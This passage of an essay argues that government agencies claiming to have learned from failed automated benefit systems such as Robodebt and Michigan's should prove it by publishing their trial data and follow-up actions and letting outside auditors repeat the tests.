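People harmed by a failed system may hear "we have learned lessons" as an attempt to end the discussion. They did not agree to be the source of those lessons, and an inquiry can take the place of consequences for years. They have reason to be suspicious. Amsterdam kept postponing its promised report on human bias, and fifteen months after the Robodebt Royal Commission reported, Australia's Department of Social Services was again rejecting a tribunal's reading of the law.

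An agency can best support its claim to have learned from a failed experiment by letting others check it. It can publish its original stopping rule, the results of the trial, the number of people wronged and repaid, and every follow-up action with its owner, deadline and test. A year later, an outside auditor can repeat the tests. In the housing office, the auditor would load the faulty file into a test copy of the software and see whether it still stopped 1,200 payments. If it did, the city's claim to have learned from the failure would be false.

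An agency chooses what to publish, so the auditor needs access to the underlying records. Publication also cannot justify a trial that should never have started.

Stopping all experiments would leave the old process's mistakes in place, and the National Audit Office advised HMRC to keep innovating despite the Child Benefit failure. That advice is easier to accept when an official cannot repeat a mistake and call it learning. Under a just culture, the first use of averaged wages can be treated as an honest error, but a launch by officials who had read why Michigan's system failed cannot.
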